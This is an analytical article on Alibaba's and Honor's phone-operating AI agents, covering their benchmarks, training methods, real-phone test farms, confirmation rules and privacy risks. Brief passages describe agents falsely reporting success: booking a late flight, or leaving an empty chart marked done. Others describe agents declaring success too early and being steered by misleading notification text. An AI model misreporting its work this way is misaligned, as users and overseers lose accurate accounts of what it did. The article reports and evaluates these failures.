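The Mobile Creative Agent lets people make pictures without learning to write detailed prompts. In Alibaba's example, one sentence produces a neatly laid-out page of a vintage-style diary. The agent works out what the user wants, then organises the steps to make it.

Alibaba says it has cut the generation process from 100 steps to 8 and can produce the first image in 3 seconds. These are probably the steps in which an image model gradually turns random noise into a picture. Alibaba used reinforcement learning and **distillation**, in which a faster model learns to reproduce the results of a slower one.

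If every step took the same time and nothing else caused a delay, 8 steps in 3 seconds would take 0.375 seconds each, and the original 100 steps would have taken 37.5 seconds. But Alibaba claims only about twice the average speed of competing products, so its competitors have presumably shortened their processes too. Using fewer steps can reduce detail or variety, and a speed figure doesn't measure image quality.

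### Testing planners on a simulated phone

Hoi also worked with Zhu and colleagues on MobilePA-Bench, a test of how well language models plan phone tasks. They built a simulated phone with 212 tools for jobs such as setting alarms, changing permissions and booking tickets. The simulated phone saves changes, so an alarm set in one step is still there in the next. It can also return errors, such as a missing permission or two contacts with the same name.

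The test has 1,705 tasks covering four abilities:

- **Tool use**: choosing a tool, filling in its details correctly and doing things in the right order.
- **Memory**: finding personal information the request leaves out, or updating what the phone has stored.
- **Skills**: following reusable procedures.
- **Sub-agents**: handing part of a job to a specialised agent, such as one that taps through apps, with the information it needs.

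The researchers tested 14 models, allowing each at most 15 steps per task. All used the same simple harness, so differences in scores should mostly reflect the models.

Each task has one of three checkers. The tool-call checker, which suits requests with one correct procedure, looks for particular actions with the right details, in the right order where necessary. The state-change checker compares the phone's data before and after the task, so the agent can reach the same result in different ways. If the user wants Monday's meeting moved to 3 p.m., the agent can edit the old entry or replace it, but it can't also delete Tuesday's meeting. The behaviour checker uses a written marking guide to assess actions that leave no simple record, such as asking a sensible question.

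Where the test relies on automated judges, a result passes only if two judges accept it. This lets fewer bad answers pass but also causes more good ones to fail. If each judge wrongly rejected 5% of good answers, independently of the other, about 10% of good answers would fail.

Some tasks have a **gate**, an extra condition that the model must meet. In a memory task, it may have to retrieve every relevant record and avoid forbidden changes. An agent that guesses the user's favourite hotel correctly would still fail if it never looked the hotel up. But an agent could guess first, search afterwards and pass, so the gate can't prove that the agent used what it found.

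Models attempt each of the 200 skill tasks twice. The first time, they see 20 skills and no ordinary tools, and must load all the skills needed for a valid procedure before doing anything else. The second time, they see 15 tools and 5 skills and may use any valid combination. They don't have to load skills first on the second attempt, because an agent that can complete the task directly shouldn't lose points for doing so.

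### Where Qwen3.8-Max loses points

Tool use counts for half of the total score, memory and skills for a fifth each, and sub-agents for a tenth. The table shows how many points each ability adds to the totals of Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer.

| Ability | Weight | Qwen3.8-Max score | Points | GPT-6 Astra score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 50% | 73.65 | 36.825 | 75.77 | 37.885 |
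| Memory | 20% | 73.14 | 14.628 | 74.73 | 14.946 |
| Skills | 20% | 75.75 | 15.150 | 93.25 | 18.650 |
| Sub-agents | 10% | 51.69 | 5.169 | 53.93 | 5.393 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **71.77** | | **76.87** |

Skills account for 3.5 points of the 5.1-point gap between the two models. Qwen3.8-Max rarely has trouble finding the right skill. In the skills-only version, it loaded a complete set of skills in time in 98% of tasks, so the loading requirement can explain at most 4 of its 97 failures across both versions. It usually failed after loading the instructions or while working without them.

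The gap in sub-agent scores comes from only two of the 89 tasks. This part was difficult for all the models, which averaged 54%. Claude Opus 5 chose the right sub-agent 83.1% of the time but met all the requirements in only 59.6% of tasks. For example, an agent can miss a requirement by sending a booking to the right sub-agent without the date.

In memory tasks, Qwen3.8-Max failed the gate 66 times out of 376. It passed the gate but failed to complete the task another 35 times. The score is therefore the product of two rates:

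82.4% passed the gate × 88.7% of those completed the task = 73.1%

Better retrieval and closer attention to the rules would help more than better execution, at least in this part of the test.

The model's weakest result in tool use was 59.8% on boundary handling, about ten points below the average for all 14 models. These tasks test whether an agent recognises that it can't do something, notices contradictory instructions and recovers from errors. For example, if a user asks for a flight that reaches Shanghai before 9 a.m. and the first one lands at 9:40, the agent should tell the user that no flight arrives in time, rather than book the 9:40 one and report success.

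Qwen3.8-Max failed 90 of the 224 boundary tasks, which test whether an agent recognizes its own limits. These tasks make up 22% of the tool-use tasks but a third of the model's tool-use failures. It scored 93.2% at keeping track of what the user was referring to, as in "move that one to Tuesday". The boundary failures are the bigger concern for a phone maker, because an agent that misses its own limits may spend money on the wrong thing.

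Zhu and colleagues used some judgement in choosing the weights. They considered the number of tasks and their apparent difficulty, but didn't measure what matters most to users. The top six models stay in the same order whether all four abilities or all runs are weighted equally. The test is also more credible because Alibaba's researchers ranked their own best model fifth. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with less than a third as many parameters, scored 73.88.

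### What extra training added

The researchers also used the simulated phone to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They gave it 4,000 new requests and rewarded the attempts that another model judged successful. Its total score rose from 66.94 to 69.25.

Tool use improved by 3.06 points, about two-thirds of the total gain. Memory improved by only 0.48 points, well within the normal variation between runs. The overall gain is less likely to be random variation, because three runs of the original model differed by less than a point, but the researchers tested only one trained version. The training and test requests differed but may have shared templates, imaginary users or tools, so the model may partly have learned how this simulator works.

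*Qwen-Planner-Agent* reports a much higher score of 77.05 for a 27-billion-parameter planner with its own harness, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 76.84. The lead is too small to mean much, since the standard deviation across the three runs of Qwen3.8-27B was 0.38 points. GPT-6 Astra also scored almost the same as it did with the simple harness, so it might do better with one designed for it.

The result supports part of Hoi's argument. A general model can plan phone tasks very well, but a small model with phone training and a suitable harness can match it and cost much less to run. The planner's output costs an estimated $2.41 per 1,000 tasks. If ten million people each gave it five tasks a day, the output would cost about $120,000 a day, or $44 million a year. Input would cost extra, and agents use far more input tokens than output tokens.

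The team also trained the planner to use fewer steps and less reasoning. Its method, CARE, adjusts the reward according to how often the model succeeds at a task. If the model rarely succeeds, it gets partial credit for progress. If its results are mixed, it is rewarded only for success. Once it succeeds reliably, wasteful attempts earn slightly less.

Even a small penalty for wasted steps can have too much influence. Many training systems subtract the group's average reward from each reward, as in the bug-fixing example, and then divide by the group's standard deviation. If eight attempts all succeed, and four efficient ones earn 0.98 while four wasteful ones earn 0.94, the average is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the results are +1 and −1. Four complete successes and four complete failures would also give +1 and −1. Training would then push the model as strongly to save a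 few steps as to finish the job, and the model might learn to skip a necessary check.

CARE avoids this by setting a minimum for the number it divides by:

minimum = √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate at which the penalty for waste begins. If p is 0.8, the minimum is 0.4, and the efficient and wasteful attempts get +0.05 and −0.05, respectively. The model still learns to save steps, but the training signal is a twentieth as strong.

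### What the simulator can't show

MobilePA-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can read a screen or tap the right button. In the sub-agent tasks, the test ends after the planner hands the job to another agent and responds appropriately. If the planner succeeds 72% of the time and the other agent then completes 90% of those jobs, the user gets the requested result about 65% of the time.

The test also makes it easier to find the right tool. In most tasks, the model gets a list of 15 tools that includes any in the reference solution. On a real phone, another part of the system has to choose that list from hundreds of tools, and the planner can't use a tool that isn't on it.

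Most tasks test one ability, while the trip to Shanghai needs several together. The 15-step limit is also tight for a task like that. The original booking could easily take ten steps if each search and payment counts separately, and replacing the cancelled flight might take another six. Honor advertises tasks of more than 100 steps, though many of those steps are probably single taps.

A simulator can't easily reproduce some of what happens on a live phone, such as an expired login, a seat that sells out during payment or an app that changes its menu overnight. It also doesn't measure battery use, one of Hoi's main reasons for tuning models to phones.

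The MAI Team addresses some of this by training its planner in three kinds of environment. Programmed simulators are fast and consistent, but engineers have to build every tool. Language models can imitate a wider range of apps, but their output is sometimes inconsistent, such as showing a room as free after the agent has booked it. Real phones give the most reliable evidence, but they are slow, expensive and hard to reset, so the team uses them only for selected tasks that depend on how a live device or service behaves.

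## How the phone agent operates apps

When the planner decides to place an order or book a seat, the Mobile-Use Agent does it in an app. 智东西 reports that Alibaba's rule is to try the app's **API** before using its screen. An API lets one program send requests directly to another. If the app has no API that the agent can call, the agent looks at the screen and taps or types as a person would. Software that works this way is called a **GUI agent**, after the graphical user interface.

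The direct routes include APIs, MCP tools, deep links (addresses that open an app at a particular page) and command-line instructions that can change a setting or move a file. In an example from *MAI-UI*, the project page for an earlier Alibaba phone agent, a user asks which of two flats is a shorter drive from an Alibaba campus. The agent makes a few calls to a map service instead of a long series of taps.

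Few apps offer such routes yet, so for now the agent will often have only the second choice. Zhang Fei, vivo's vice-president for AI, said at Apsara that phones and their services developed around the mobile internet and weren't ready for agents.

### One coffee order, two routes

Suppose a user asks for an iced latte with less sugar, delivered to her office. If the coffee app has an interface for agents, the phone agent might be able to place the order with three calls to it.

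| Stage | Through an interface | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shop | Search by name | Open the app, close an advert, tap the search box, type the name, tap the shop |
| Choose the drink | Fetch the menu | Scroll to the latte, tap it, choose ice, choose less sugar, add it to the basket |
| Prepare the order | Send the drink, options and address | Open the basket, tap checkout, open the address list, choose the office |
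| **Total** | 3 calls | 14 actions |

On either route, the user then confirms the payment. 智东西 reports that the system Alibaba and Honor built together takes 3.6 seconds per screen operation, so 14 actions would take about 50 seconds. If a call takes three seconds, including the model's thinking time, the interface's three calls would take nine seconds. The interface also has fewer steps that can fail, so if each step works 99% of the time, the agent would complete 97% of orders through the interface and 87% on the screen.

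A deep link falls in between. It could open the shop's page directly and replace the first five actions with one.

An agent can use more of an app's features through the screen than through a programming interface. A coffee company might let agents order drinks through its programming interface but not redeem a voucher, while its customers can do both by hand. An agent that can read the screen can in principle do both too, unless the app's owner blocks it.

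The two routes also fail differently. If the company changes its API, the call usually returns an error that the agent can read, but if it redesigns the app, the agent may tap the wrong drink and carry on. Switching between routes brings back the risk of paying twice. If the call that places an order times out, the agent should check the list of recent orders before it starts again on the screen.

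### Tests of agents that can do both

In June, researchers at Tencent tested a very similar rule in *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang et al., 2026). Their harness uses commands and tools where possible, and passes a job to a screen-operating model only when necessary. They tested ByteDance's Seed2.0-Pro on 124 tasks, both inside the harness and operating the phone on its own. The harness raised the model's success rate from 62.1% to 75.0%.

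| Type of task | Number | Model alone | With the harness | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone settings and functions | 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% | +4 |
| One app, mainly on the screen | 30 | 76.7% | 63.3% | −4 |
| Work that tools can assist | 35 | 28.6% | 74.3% | +16 |
| Several apps | 29 | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The net gain is 16 tasks, the same as the gain on tasks that tools can help with, such as making a chart and emailing it. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because some automatic checks test whether the model called a particular tool, which a model working only on the screen can't do.

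The harness made the agent worse at ordinary tasks within a single app. One cause could be vague instructions from the controlling model to the screen-operating model, which Li and colleagues list as a possible failure. A phone maker that adds an interface-first layer should therefore check that its agent hasn't become worse at tapping. In a separate measurement, the harness averaged 155 seconds per task, compared with 202 for a screen-only agent.

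Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, found a smaller benefit. They had AI agents write and test tools for Android apps, then let Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash use them alongside taps. Over 335 tasks, its success rate rose from 74.7% to 79.2%, and the average steps per task fell from 8.1 to 6.5. About a tenth of the tool calls ended in an error, so direct routes can fail too.

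These tools read and change data stored on the phone, which works for notes and calendars. A coffee order, however, has to reach the coffee company's server. Lee and colleagues left out tasks in the Instagram and Walmart apps because those apps depend on remote servers.

### The closest published design

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, written by Zhou, Tong and colleagues in July 2026, gives the fullest description of how an Alibaba agent operates a screen. Alibaba launched Qwen-UI-Agent on 20 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen-UI-Agent，移动端基准超越GPT 5.6与Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

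Qwen-UI-Agent is not known to be the model in Qwen Intelligence. Steven Hoi, who runs the phone business, co-wrote the report, so Qwen-UI-Agent and Qwen Intelligence probably share technology. But Zhang reports that Honor is developing specialised models with Alibaba, and Honor's phones may use one of those.

The main version has 27 billion parameters and builds on the Qwen 3.5 models, according to *阿里把AI扔进100台真机里“军训”，玩转各种屏幕！这和AI手机还有啥区别？* (陈, 2026). Another version has 35 billion parameters but takes less compute to run because it uses only 3 billion per token. The smallest version has 4 billion.

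Like the planner, all versions work in a loop. At step t, the model makes this decision:

(rₜ, aₜ) = π(I, oₜ, hₜ)

Here I is the user's instruction, and oₜ is what the model can observe, which includes the current screenshot and any results from commands or API calls. The history, hₜ, contains its earlier observations, reasoning and actions. The model, π, writes its reasoning, rₜ, and chooses an action, aₜ. The harness then carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.

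In the coffee order, the first screenshot might show an advert covering the menu. The model reasons that it has to close the advert and outputs a click at the coordinates of the small cross. The next screenshot shows whether that worked.

The model has 12 actions to choose from:

| Kind | Actions |
|---|---|
| Screen | `click`, `double_click`, `long_press`, `type`, `open` (an app), `drag`, `system_button`, `wait` |
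| Command line | `cli_command` |
| Interface | `api_call` |
| Control | `ask_user`, `terminate` |

The agent can use `ask_user` to request a missing detail, such as the size of a latte, or to get permission before it pays or shares sensitive data. 陈 reports that the model refuses illegal or high-risk requests and stops for confirmation before payments, deletions and privacy authorisations.

Qwen Intelligence has similar rules. It also leaves users to do anything a platform requires people to do themselves, such as posting comments. Qwen-UI-Agent is less restricted. In one demonstration, it checked a video's weight-loss claims and posted a correction on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

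Zhou and colleagues say that more systematic safety tests are still needed. Li and colleagues ran a small test with other models in their harness, and the models refused 80% to 90% of dangerous actions. That rate is far too low for an agent that can spend money, so ordinary software should also block a payment until the user approves it.

### Several actions at once

The model can also output a **batch**, a list of actions that the harness carries out without calling the model again. In the coffee order, one batch could be tapping the search box, typing the shop's name and pressing enter.

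In two sets of desktop tasks, the model performed about 40% of its actions in batches averaging 3.1 actions each. Each batch took one decision, so the model made about 73 decisions for every 100 actions. One batch used 21 actions to fill in an email and stopped when a window for choosing the attachment opened.

Batches may save less time on phones because the model can't see what happens between actions. If an advert appears after the first tap, the second tap may open it. The model tries to end each batch when it needs a new screenshot to choose the next action, but it can't predict every interruption.

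### Practising on real phones

Apps on simulated phones are more predictable than those on real phones. Zhou and colleagues examined every failure of an older general model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, in two tests on real phones. Misreading the screen caused 24.7% of the failures. The model often mistook the grey hint in a search box for typed text and kept trying to delete it. Hidden or deeply nested functions caused another 19.5% of failures, and pop-ups and similar interruptions caused 18.2%.

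*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival agent from the phone maker Xiaomi, reports that many commercial apps detect simulated phones and won't run on them. Xiaomi therefore trains its agent mainly on hundreds of physical phones and uses simulators as a supplement.

Alibaba's farm has over 100 real phones and more than 150 apps. A scheduler tracks whether each phone is online and each account is logged in, then gives a task to a phone that can run it. If the phone fails, the scheduler moves the task elsewhere and keeps the phone out of use until somebody inspects it. A separate AI agent plays the user, answering questions and giving permission.

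Each phone can also run several apps on separate virtual displays. This raised the farm's output about 20-fold, so 100 phones can do roughly the work of 2,000 that run one task each.

### Rewards for steps and for whole tasks

The team first trained separate versions of the model for phones, desktops and websites on successful attempts, and later merged the versions. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed.

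The first round scored single actions:

reward = F × (w₁C + w₂CQ − λ₁S − λ₂L)

F is 1 if the harness can read the action and 0 otherwise. C measures whether the model chose the right type of action, and Q measures the details, such as how close a tap came to its target. S penalizes a wrong sensitive action, and L penalizes repeating earlier actions. The constants w₁, w₂, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

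The model's score rose from 72.9% to 82.4% in situations where it tended to repeat useless actions, and from 81.0% to 86.2% in those where it tended to declare success too early. Rare actions such as `ask_user` improved too, but their average reward reached only 77.9%, compared with 92.3% for common actions such as clicking. The agent may therefore still be relatively weak at knowing when to ask the user.

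The second round, online reinforcement learning, rewarded only completed tasks, some of which took more than 100 steps. As in the bug-fixing example, the team compared several attempts at each task, and a program checked the final state of the phone or computer. The team had about 10,000 tasks with automatic checkers and could run about 10,000 simulated environments at once.

Training on hard tasks wastes a lot of computing at first. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a success to learn from. At a 50% success rate, over 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. The training system therefore devotes most attempts to tasks of medium difficulty. It samples the hardest tasks occasionally and moves them into full training once the model starts to solve them.

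After this round, the model checked its work more often. In one desktop task, the earlier version made an empty chart and reported success, while the new version reopened the file and fixed the problem.

Some independent evidence supports combining real phones with simulators. Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Tencent model in three ways in *Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use* and had people judge it on 150 real-phone tasks. It completed 55 tasks after learning from examples, 61 after reinforcement learning on real apps, and 68 when the reinforcement learning also included simulated apps. The same changes raised its score on AndroidWorld, a simulated test, from 60.3% to 83.2%, so gains in a simulator can be much larger than gains on a real phone.

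### An automated supply of tasks

AI agents also produce much of Qwen-UI-Agent's training material. They list what an app can do, write tasks that use those functions, and fill a simulated phone with suitable data. For example, they can invent a student about to submit a paper and create matching emails, files, photos and calendar entries.

After the model attempts the tasks, another AI model judges each step and keeps useful parts of failed attempts, such as steps where the first model corrected a mistake. An analysis agent then sorts the failures by cause and plans the next round. For instance, if the model often prepares a message without sending it, the next round includes more tasks that end with pressing "send".

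Xiaomi's loop relies more on people, who replay failed attempts, mark the critical mistake and supply the correct action. This is slower, but it doesn't depend on an AI judge recognising what went wrong.

Alibaba's loop also still needs people to monitor progress and correct errors. Zhou and colleagues tried to automate the whole process and found that current models couldn't do it reliably. Two months later, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max's "fully automated" self-improvement run, and the earlier finding adds to the doubt about how often engineers stepped in during that run.

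### Starting from a notification

Qwen-UI-Agent's harness can begin a job before the user asks. It reads phone notifications, with permission for each app, and turns the useful ones into events. It then connects each event to an "affair", a record of something ongoing, such as a business trip. For example, it might connect a cancelled flight and a meeting reminder to the same trip, which helps the agent detect that the cancellation could disrupt the meeting.

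The harness then suggests a task immediately, adds it to a to-do list or does nothing. It can look up trains or compare travel times on its own, but the user has to approve payments, bookings and messages. It also records which suggestions the user accepts, changes or ignores, and uses this record to adjust later ones.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with a cancelled flight and a morning briefing, but don't measure how often the suggestions are useful. False alarms could be a serious problem. If a phone receives 100 notifications a day and two need action, a harness that reacts wrongly to 5% of the others makes about five unnecessary suggestions a day. Notifications can also contain misleading text from strangers, so the agent should confirm a cancellation with the airline before acting on it.

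### The scores

All the results below come from Zhou and colleagues. They include rival makers' published scores as well as tests that the team ran itself.

| Model | MobileWorld, screen-only tasks | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily | OSWorld-v2, fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.5% | 13.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | 92.6% | – |
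| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | 93.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% | 93.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 13.0% |

Qwen-UI-Agent, with 27 billion parameters, beat much larger models on phone tasks, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Its cheaper version scored 65.0% on MobileWorld and 87.4% on MobileWorld-Real, so a phone maker that chose it to save money would give up some reliability.

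The **MobileWorld** benchmark runs on a simulated phone and allows 50 steps per task. *MobileWorld*, by Kong, Zhang and colleagues, divides the 201 tasks into 117 that use only the screen, 44 that involve talking to the user and 40 that use MCP tools. The 82.1% score covers only the first group, a detail that 凤凰网科技 left out. It therefore measures how well the agent operates the screen, but not whether it chooses sensibly between tools and the screen or asks the right questions.

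With 117 tasks, chance could move the score by about seven points in either direction. Qwen-UI-Agent's 24-point lead over Gemini is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its nine-point lead over Seed might be. With the step limit doubled to 100, Qwen-UI-Agent completed four more tasks, raising its score to 85.5%.

**AndroidDaily** tests everyday tasks on real phones. It is the only one of the three phone tests that the Qwen-UI-Agent team did not help build, so Qwen-UI-Agent's first place there is reassuring. It fails 2.5% of the time, about half Seed's rate of 4.8%.

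On OSWorld-v2, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, Qwen-UI-Agent fully completed only 13.9% of the tasks and scored 40.0% with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only about a fifth. Skill at short phone tasks evidently doesn't carry over to long desktop tasks.

### How far to trust the 92.2%

MobileWorld-Real contains 409 human-written tasks in 104 apps, run on live phones. The Qwen-UI-Agent team built the test and runs it on the same phone system it uses for training. The team kept the test tasks out of the training data, but the agent had probably practised in many of the same apps. That practice is useful preparation for a phone agent, but it makes the comparison with general models less even. Qwen-UI-Agent leads Seed by about 14 tasks.

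All five rivals in the table with scores on both tests did better on MobileWorld-Real than on the simulated MobileWorld, four by at least 15 points and one by ten. Real phones are harder to use than simulated ones, so the tasks in MobileWorld-Real must be easier. The test also avoids tasks that need a particular past order, basket or bank card, because the team can't reliably restore those between runs. It therefore provides little evidence of how well an agent handles refunds, for example.

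The scores come from an automatic judge because outsiders can't inspect commercial apps' internal data. Five AI models review every screenshot and action, then vote on whether the agent succeeded, failed or ran into a fault in the environment, such as an expired login.

The team compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 666 attempts that had a clear human verdict, and the two agreed on 618 (92.8%). The judge passed 17 attempts that people considered failures by the agent, and failed 15 that people had passed. These mistakes almost cancel out, so the success rate was 73.8% according to the judge and 73.9% according to people.

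A better agent has more successes that the judge could mark as failures, and fewer failures that it could mark as successes. With the same error rates, a measured score of 92.2% would correspond to a true score of about 95%. The judge therefore probably doesn't inflate Qwen-UI-Agent's score, unless it is more lenient towards some models than others. Zhou and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy for each model.

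Leaving environment faults out of the score makes a bigger difference to users. This is fair when comparing models, but a customer whose coffee order fails because of an expired login still doesn't get the order. People found such faults in 4.4% of the 666 attempts. At that rate, a score of 92.2% would mean that users get what they asked for about 88% of the time.

Other companies' results also give reason for some caution. Xiaomi's agent scored 72.0% on the company's own real-phone test, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison with Alibaba's. Tencent's PhoneBuddy-4B, the small model that Tang and colleagues trained, is easier to compare because Alibaba tested it too. It scored 53.5% on Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real, while its best version completed 45.3% of Tencent's 150 tasks, as judged by people. Alibaba doesn't say which version it used, but its test seems somewhat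 easier than Tencent's. Tencent's model also remained weak at tasks that span several apps, the kind Alibaba most wants to sell.

Slowness may put users off sooner than errors do. Zhou and colleagues call delay a major obstacle to practical use, because every step needs a new screenshot and another decision. In one demonstration, the agent took 27 steps to look up an address, find a popular café nearby and read what people recommended there. At 3.6 seconds a step, this would take over a minute and a half. Running the task on a virtual display lets the user do other things on the phone while waiting for the answer.

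## The first phones, and the permission of users, app owners and regulators

Honor launched the Magic9 series, the first phones sold with Qwen Intelligence, on 28 September 2026. Prices start at 3,999 yuan (about US$570) after a government subsidy, as 黄 (2026) reports in *旗舰手机的中场战事*. Alibaba and Honor say the Robot Phone, which has a camera on a motorised gimbal and costs at least 9,999 yuan, also supports the platform. Honor launched that phone on 12 August, according to 张 (2026) in *荣耀将在9月开发者大会发布Agentic OS预览版，并升级新一代YOYO智能体*. That was six weeks before Alibaba announced Qwen Intelligence, so early buyers presumably get the platform through a software update.

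The Magic9 runs MagicOS 11, Honor's version of Android, and its agent is called YOYO. Honor planned to let Magic9 owners preview a more ambitious system, Agentic OS, from October, according to DoNews' *MagicOS 11发布*.

Honor says that first-hour sales were 208% higher than for the previous generation, or about triple, but it didn't say how many phones it sold. It also advertised the series heavily for its cameras, developed with the film-equipment maker ARRI, so the sales are weak evidence that people want a phone agent. YOYO's 160 million monthly users don't show this either, because they include people with older phones.

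### What the 91.8% measures

智东西 reported that Alibaba and Honor's joint system has an overall task accuracy of 91.8%, takes 3.6 seconds per screen operation, handles tasks of more than 100 steps and completes about 90% of services from start to finish. At 3.6 seconds each, 100 screen operations take six minutes, while a person who taps every two seconds would need a little over three. On long tasks, the agent saves the user effort but not time, so it helps most when the user can do something else while it works.

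Honor had published nearly the same figures for MagicOS 11 a week before Apsara, but described them differently. *一句话实现百步任务，荣耀走出对话框* (常, 2026) gives 91.8% as the rate at which YOYO understands what the user wants. In October, 凤凰网科技 reported the same number from Honor's chief AI scientist, Huang Fei, as task accuracy.

| Date | Who gave the figure | What 91.8% stands for | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
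| 15 September | Honor | Understanding the request | 90.4% |
| 22 September | Alibaba and Honor | Overall task accuracy | 90% |
| 28 September | Li Jian, Honor's chief executive | Task accuracy, and also accurate completion | 91.8% |
| 23 October | Huang Fei | Overall task accuracy | Not given |

If 90.4% is the share of all requests that YOYO completes, it fails about one time in ten. If it is the share of correctly understood requests that YOYO completes, YOYO completes only 83% of all requests (0.918 × 0.904). Alibaba calls its 90% an "end-to-end" rate, which favours the first reading.

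The reported results are 93% for simple tasks and 87% for complex ones, so the 91.8% average implies that simple tasks made up 80% of the total. Someone who mainly wants help with complex tasks should expect something closer to 87%.

The 90.4% completion rate probably doesn't apply to the longest tasks, which take "more than 100 steps", because completing 100-step tasks at that rate would require 99.9% reliability at each step, including retries. Honor hasn't published a success rate for tasks that long.

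### How much of this is Qwen

Alibaba supplies the basic models, while Honor supplies the operating system, hardware adaptation and examples of how people use their phones, according to 松果财经's *荣耀与阿里加深合作，AI手机是谁的必争之地？* (2026). Together they are developing five specialised models. Yicai Global lists five abilities they are adapting: on-device perception, visual understanding, quick responses, complex reasoning and operating screens.

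Li gave Alibaba much of the credit at the Magic9 launch. He said Honor had previously used an open-source model with 14 billion parameters for planning and execution, and that the model built with Alibaba has 397 billion, about 28 times as many. But in March, Honor had announced its own planning model with 30 billion parameters in *Glory releases the intelligent body basic model MagicAgent for open source globally* (2026). In October, Huang described Honor's own Magic family of models as the core of the system.

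Besides changing the model, Honor rebuilt the harness, which it calls YOYO Harness, and nearly doubled the number of tools to over 700, according to 智东西. The maximum task length rose from 14 steps to more than 100. Any of these changes could have improved the results. To separate their effects, Honor would need to run the new harness with the old model on the same tasks, and it hasn't published such a test.

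Alibaba probably contributed a lot, since a much bigger model should plan better. But another phone maker that bought Qwen Intelligence couldn't count on reaching 91.8%, because it wouldn't get Honor's harness or Honor's years of work on YOYO.

### Reviews and other customers

The most detailed outside trial took place before the phones went on sale. A reporter for 智东西 asked YOYO to book a direct flight from Beijing to Dali, plan five days there, save the plan as a note and set a reminder to pack. YOYO worked through several dozen steps, and the reporter touched the screen only to confirm at the end.

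This task is realistic, and most phone assistants could not have managed it a year earlier. However, the article appeared on the day Honor presented MagicOS 11, drew on interviews with Honor's managers and praised the product throughout. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single trial. A reviewer would need about 140 varied tasks to measure a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points.

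No independent test of that kind seems to have appeared by early December. When the phones reached the market, 第一财经 warned that completing one complicated operation is different from working reliably across many apps.

Alibaba doesn't appear to have announced a deal with Oppo, Vivo or any other phone maker since Apsara either.

### What the agent may do without asking

智东西 describes a rule with three parts that limits what Alibaba's phone agent can do. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

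| Type of action | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or high-risk | Refuses | Getting into somebody else's account |
| Spending money, deleting data and other important decisions | Asks the user to confirm | Buying the train ticket to Shanghai |
| Anything a platform requires a person to do | Hands it back to the user | Posting a comment |

The agent can buy a ticket if the user approves it, but she has to post a comment herself, even if she approves it.

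Jiao Haitao, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, recommends something similar. According to *How Phone Makers And App Developers View The AI Phone Debate*, he wants a second confirmation for critical actions and no delegation of social interactions or subjective decisions. His proposal is stricter than Alibaba's rule: it would, for example, prevent an agent from sending a friend birthday wishes, even on a platform that allows it.

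Many actions don't fit clearly into Alibaba's categories. Starting a free trial costs nothing at first but may lead to a monthly charge. Sending the user's location to a stranger neither spends money nor deletes anything. A cautious phone maker would require confirmation for both.

The confirmation should also cover the exact amount, recipient and item. If a fare rises from 620 to 790 yuan while the user is reading the message, the agent should ask again, because the user would be agreeing only to the old fare.

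Standing instructions make this harder. MagicOS 11 has 40 kinds of trigger and more than 130 actions, so an agent can start work when a message arrives or the user reaches a certain place. In one of 常's examples, YOYO checks a share price at 9:30 every morning and warns the user if it has fallen by more than 3%. A mistaken warning is harmless, but an instruction to sell the shares would need fresh approval each time, because the user may have forgotten setting it up.

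A confirmation rule works only if the software recognises which actions need it. If the model decides for itself whether a button leads to a payment, it will sometimes be wrong. Payment apps provide a second barrier when they require a password or fingerprint, but many Chinese apps let users make small payments without either. First-time users of a phone agent would be wise to turn that option off.

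Alibaba says it has opened four test sets to other developers. They cover planning, tasks across several apps, tasks on real phones and safe behaviour in risky situations. 智东西 gives no score for Honor's phones on the safety set. That score would be more useful to buyers than another accuracy figure, provided agents also lose points for refusing harmless requests.

### What leaves the phone

The model with 397 billion parameters takes up about 199 GB at four bits per parameter, far too much for a phone, so it has to run on servers.

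Planning the trip to Shanghai would then mean sending the user's request off the phone, along with the information needed to fulfil it, such as her meetings and hotel budget. Screenshots may also leave the phone, because Li described the large model as handling both planning and execution, but this isn't clear from the published accounts of the system.

Screenshots are the bigger privacy risk because they capture whatever is on the screen. A task with 100 screen operations could produce 100 screenshots. If a friend's message or a bank's one-time code appears at the top of the screen during a coffee order, the agent captures that too. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for processing sensitive information, such as financial accounts. The user's consent doesn't obviously cover her friend.

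Phone makers can reduce the risk by running the coffee app on a separate virtual display, where other apps' notifications don't appear, and by hiding codes and names before sending an image. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, wants agents to do as much as possible on the phone and delete data from the cloud immediately after use. He told 上海证券报, a financial newspaper, that he also wants compulsory security audits by independent organisations.

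Immediate deletion conflicts with two other goals. An agent that adapts to its user has to keep some information about her, and a company investigating a wrong payment needs a record of what happened. The company could keep a list of actions and approvals and delete the screenshots.

Honor should also explain what it means by contributing real examples of phone use. The examples could be common requests written by its staff, or they could come from customers' own activity. If they come from customers, people need to know whether Alibaba receives them and whether it trains models on them.

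### The Doubao phone

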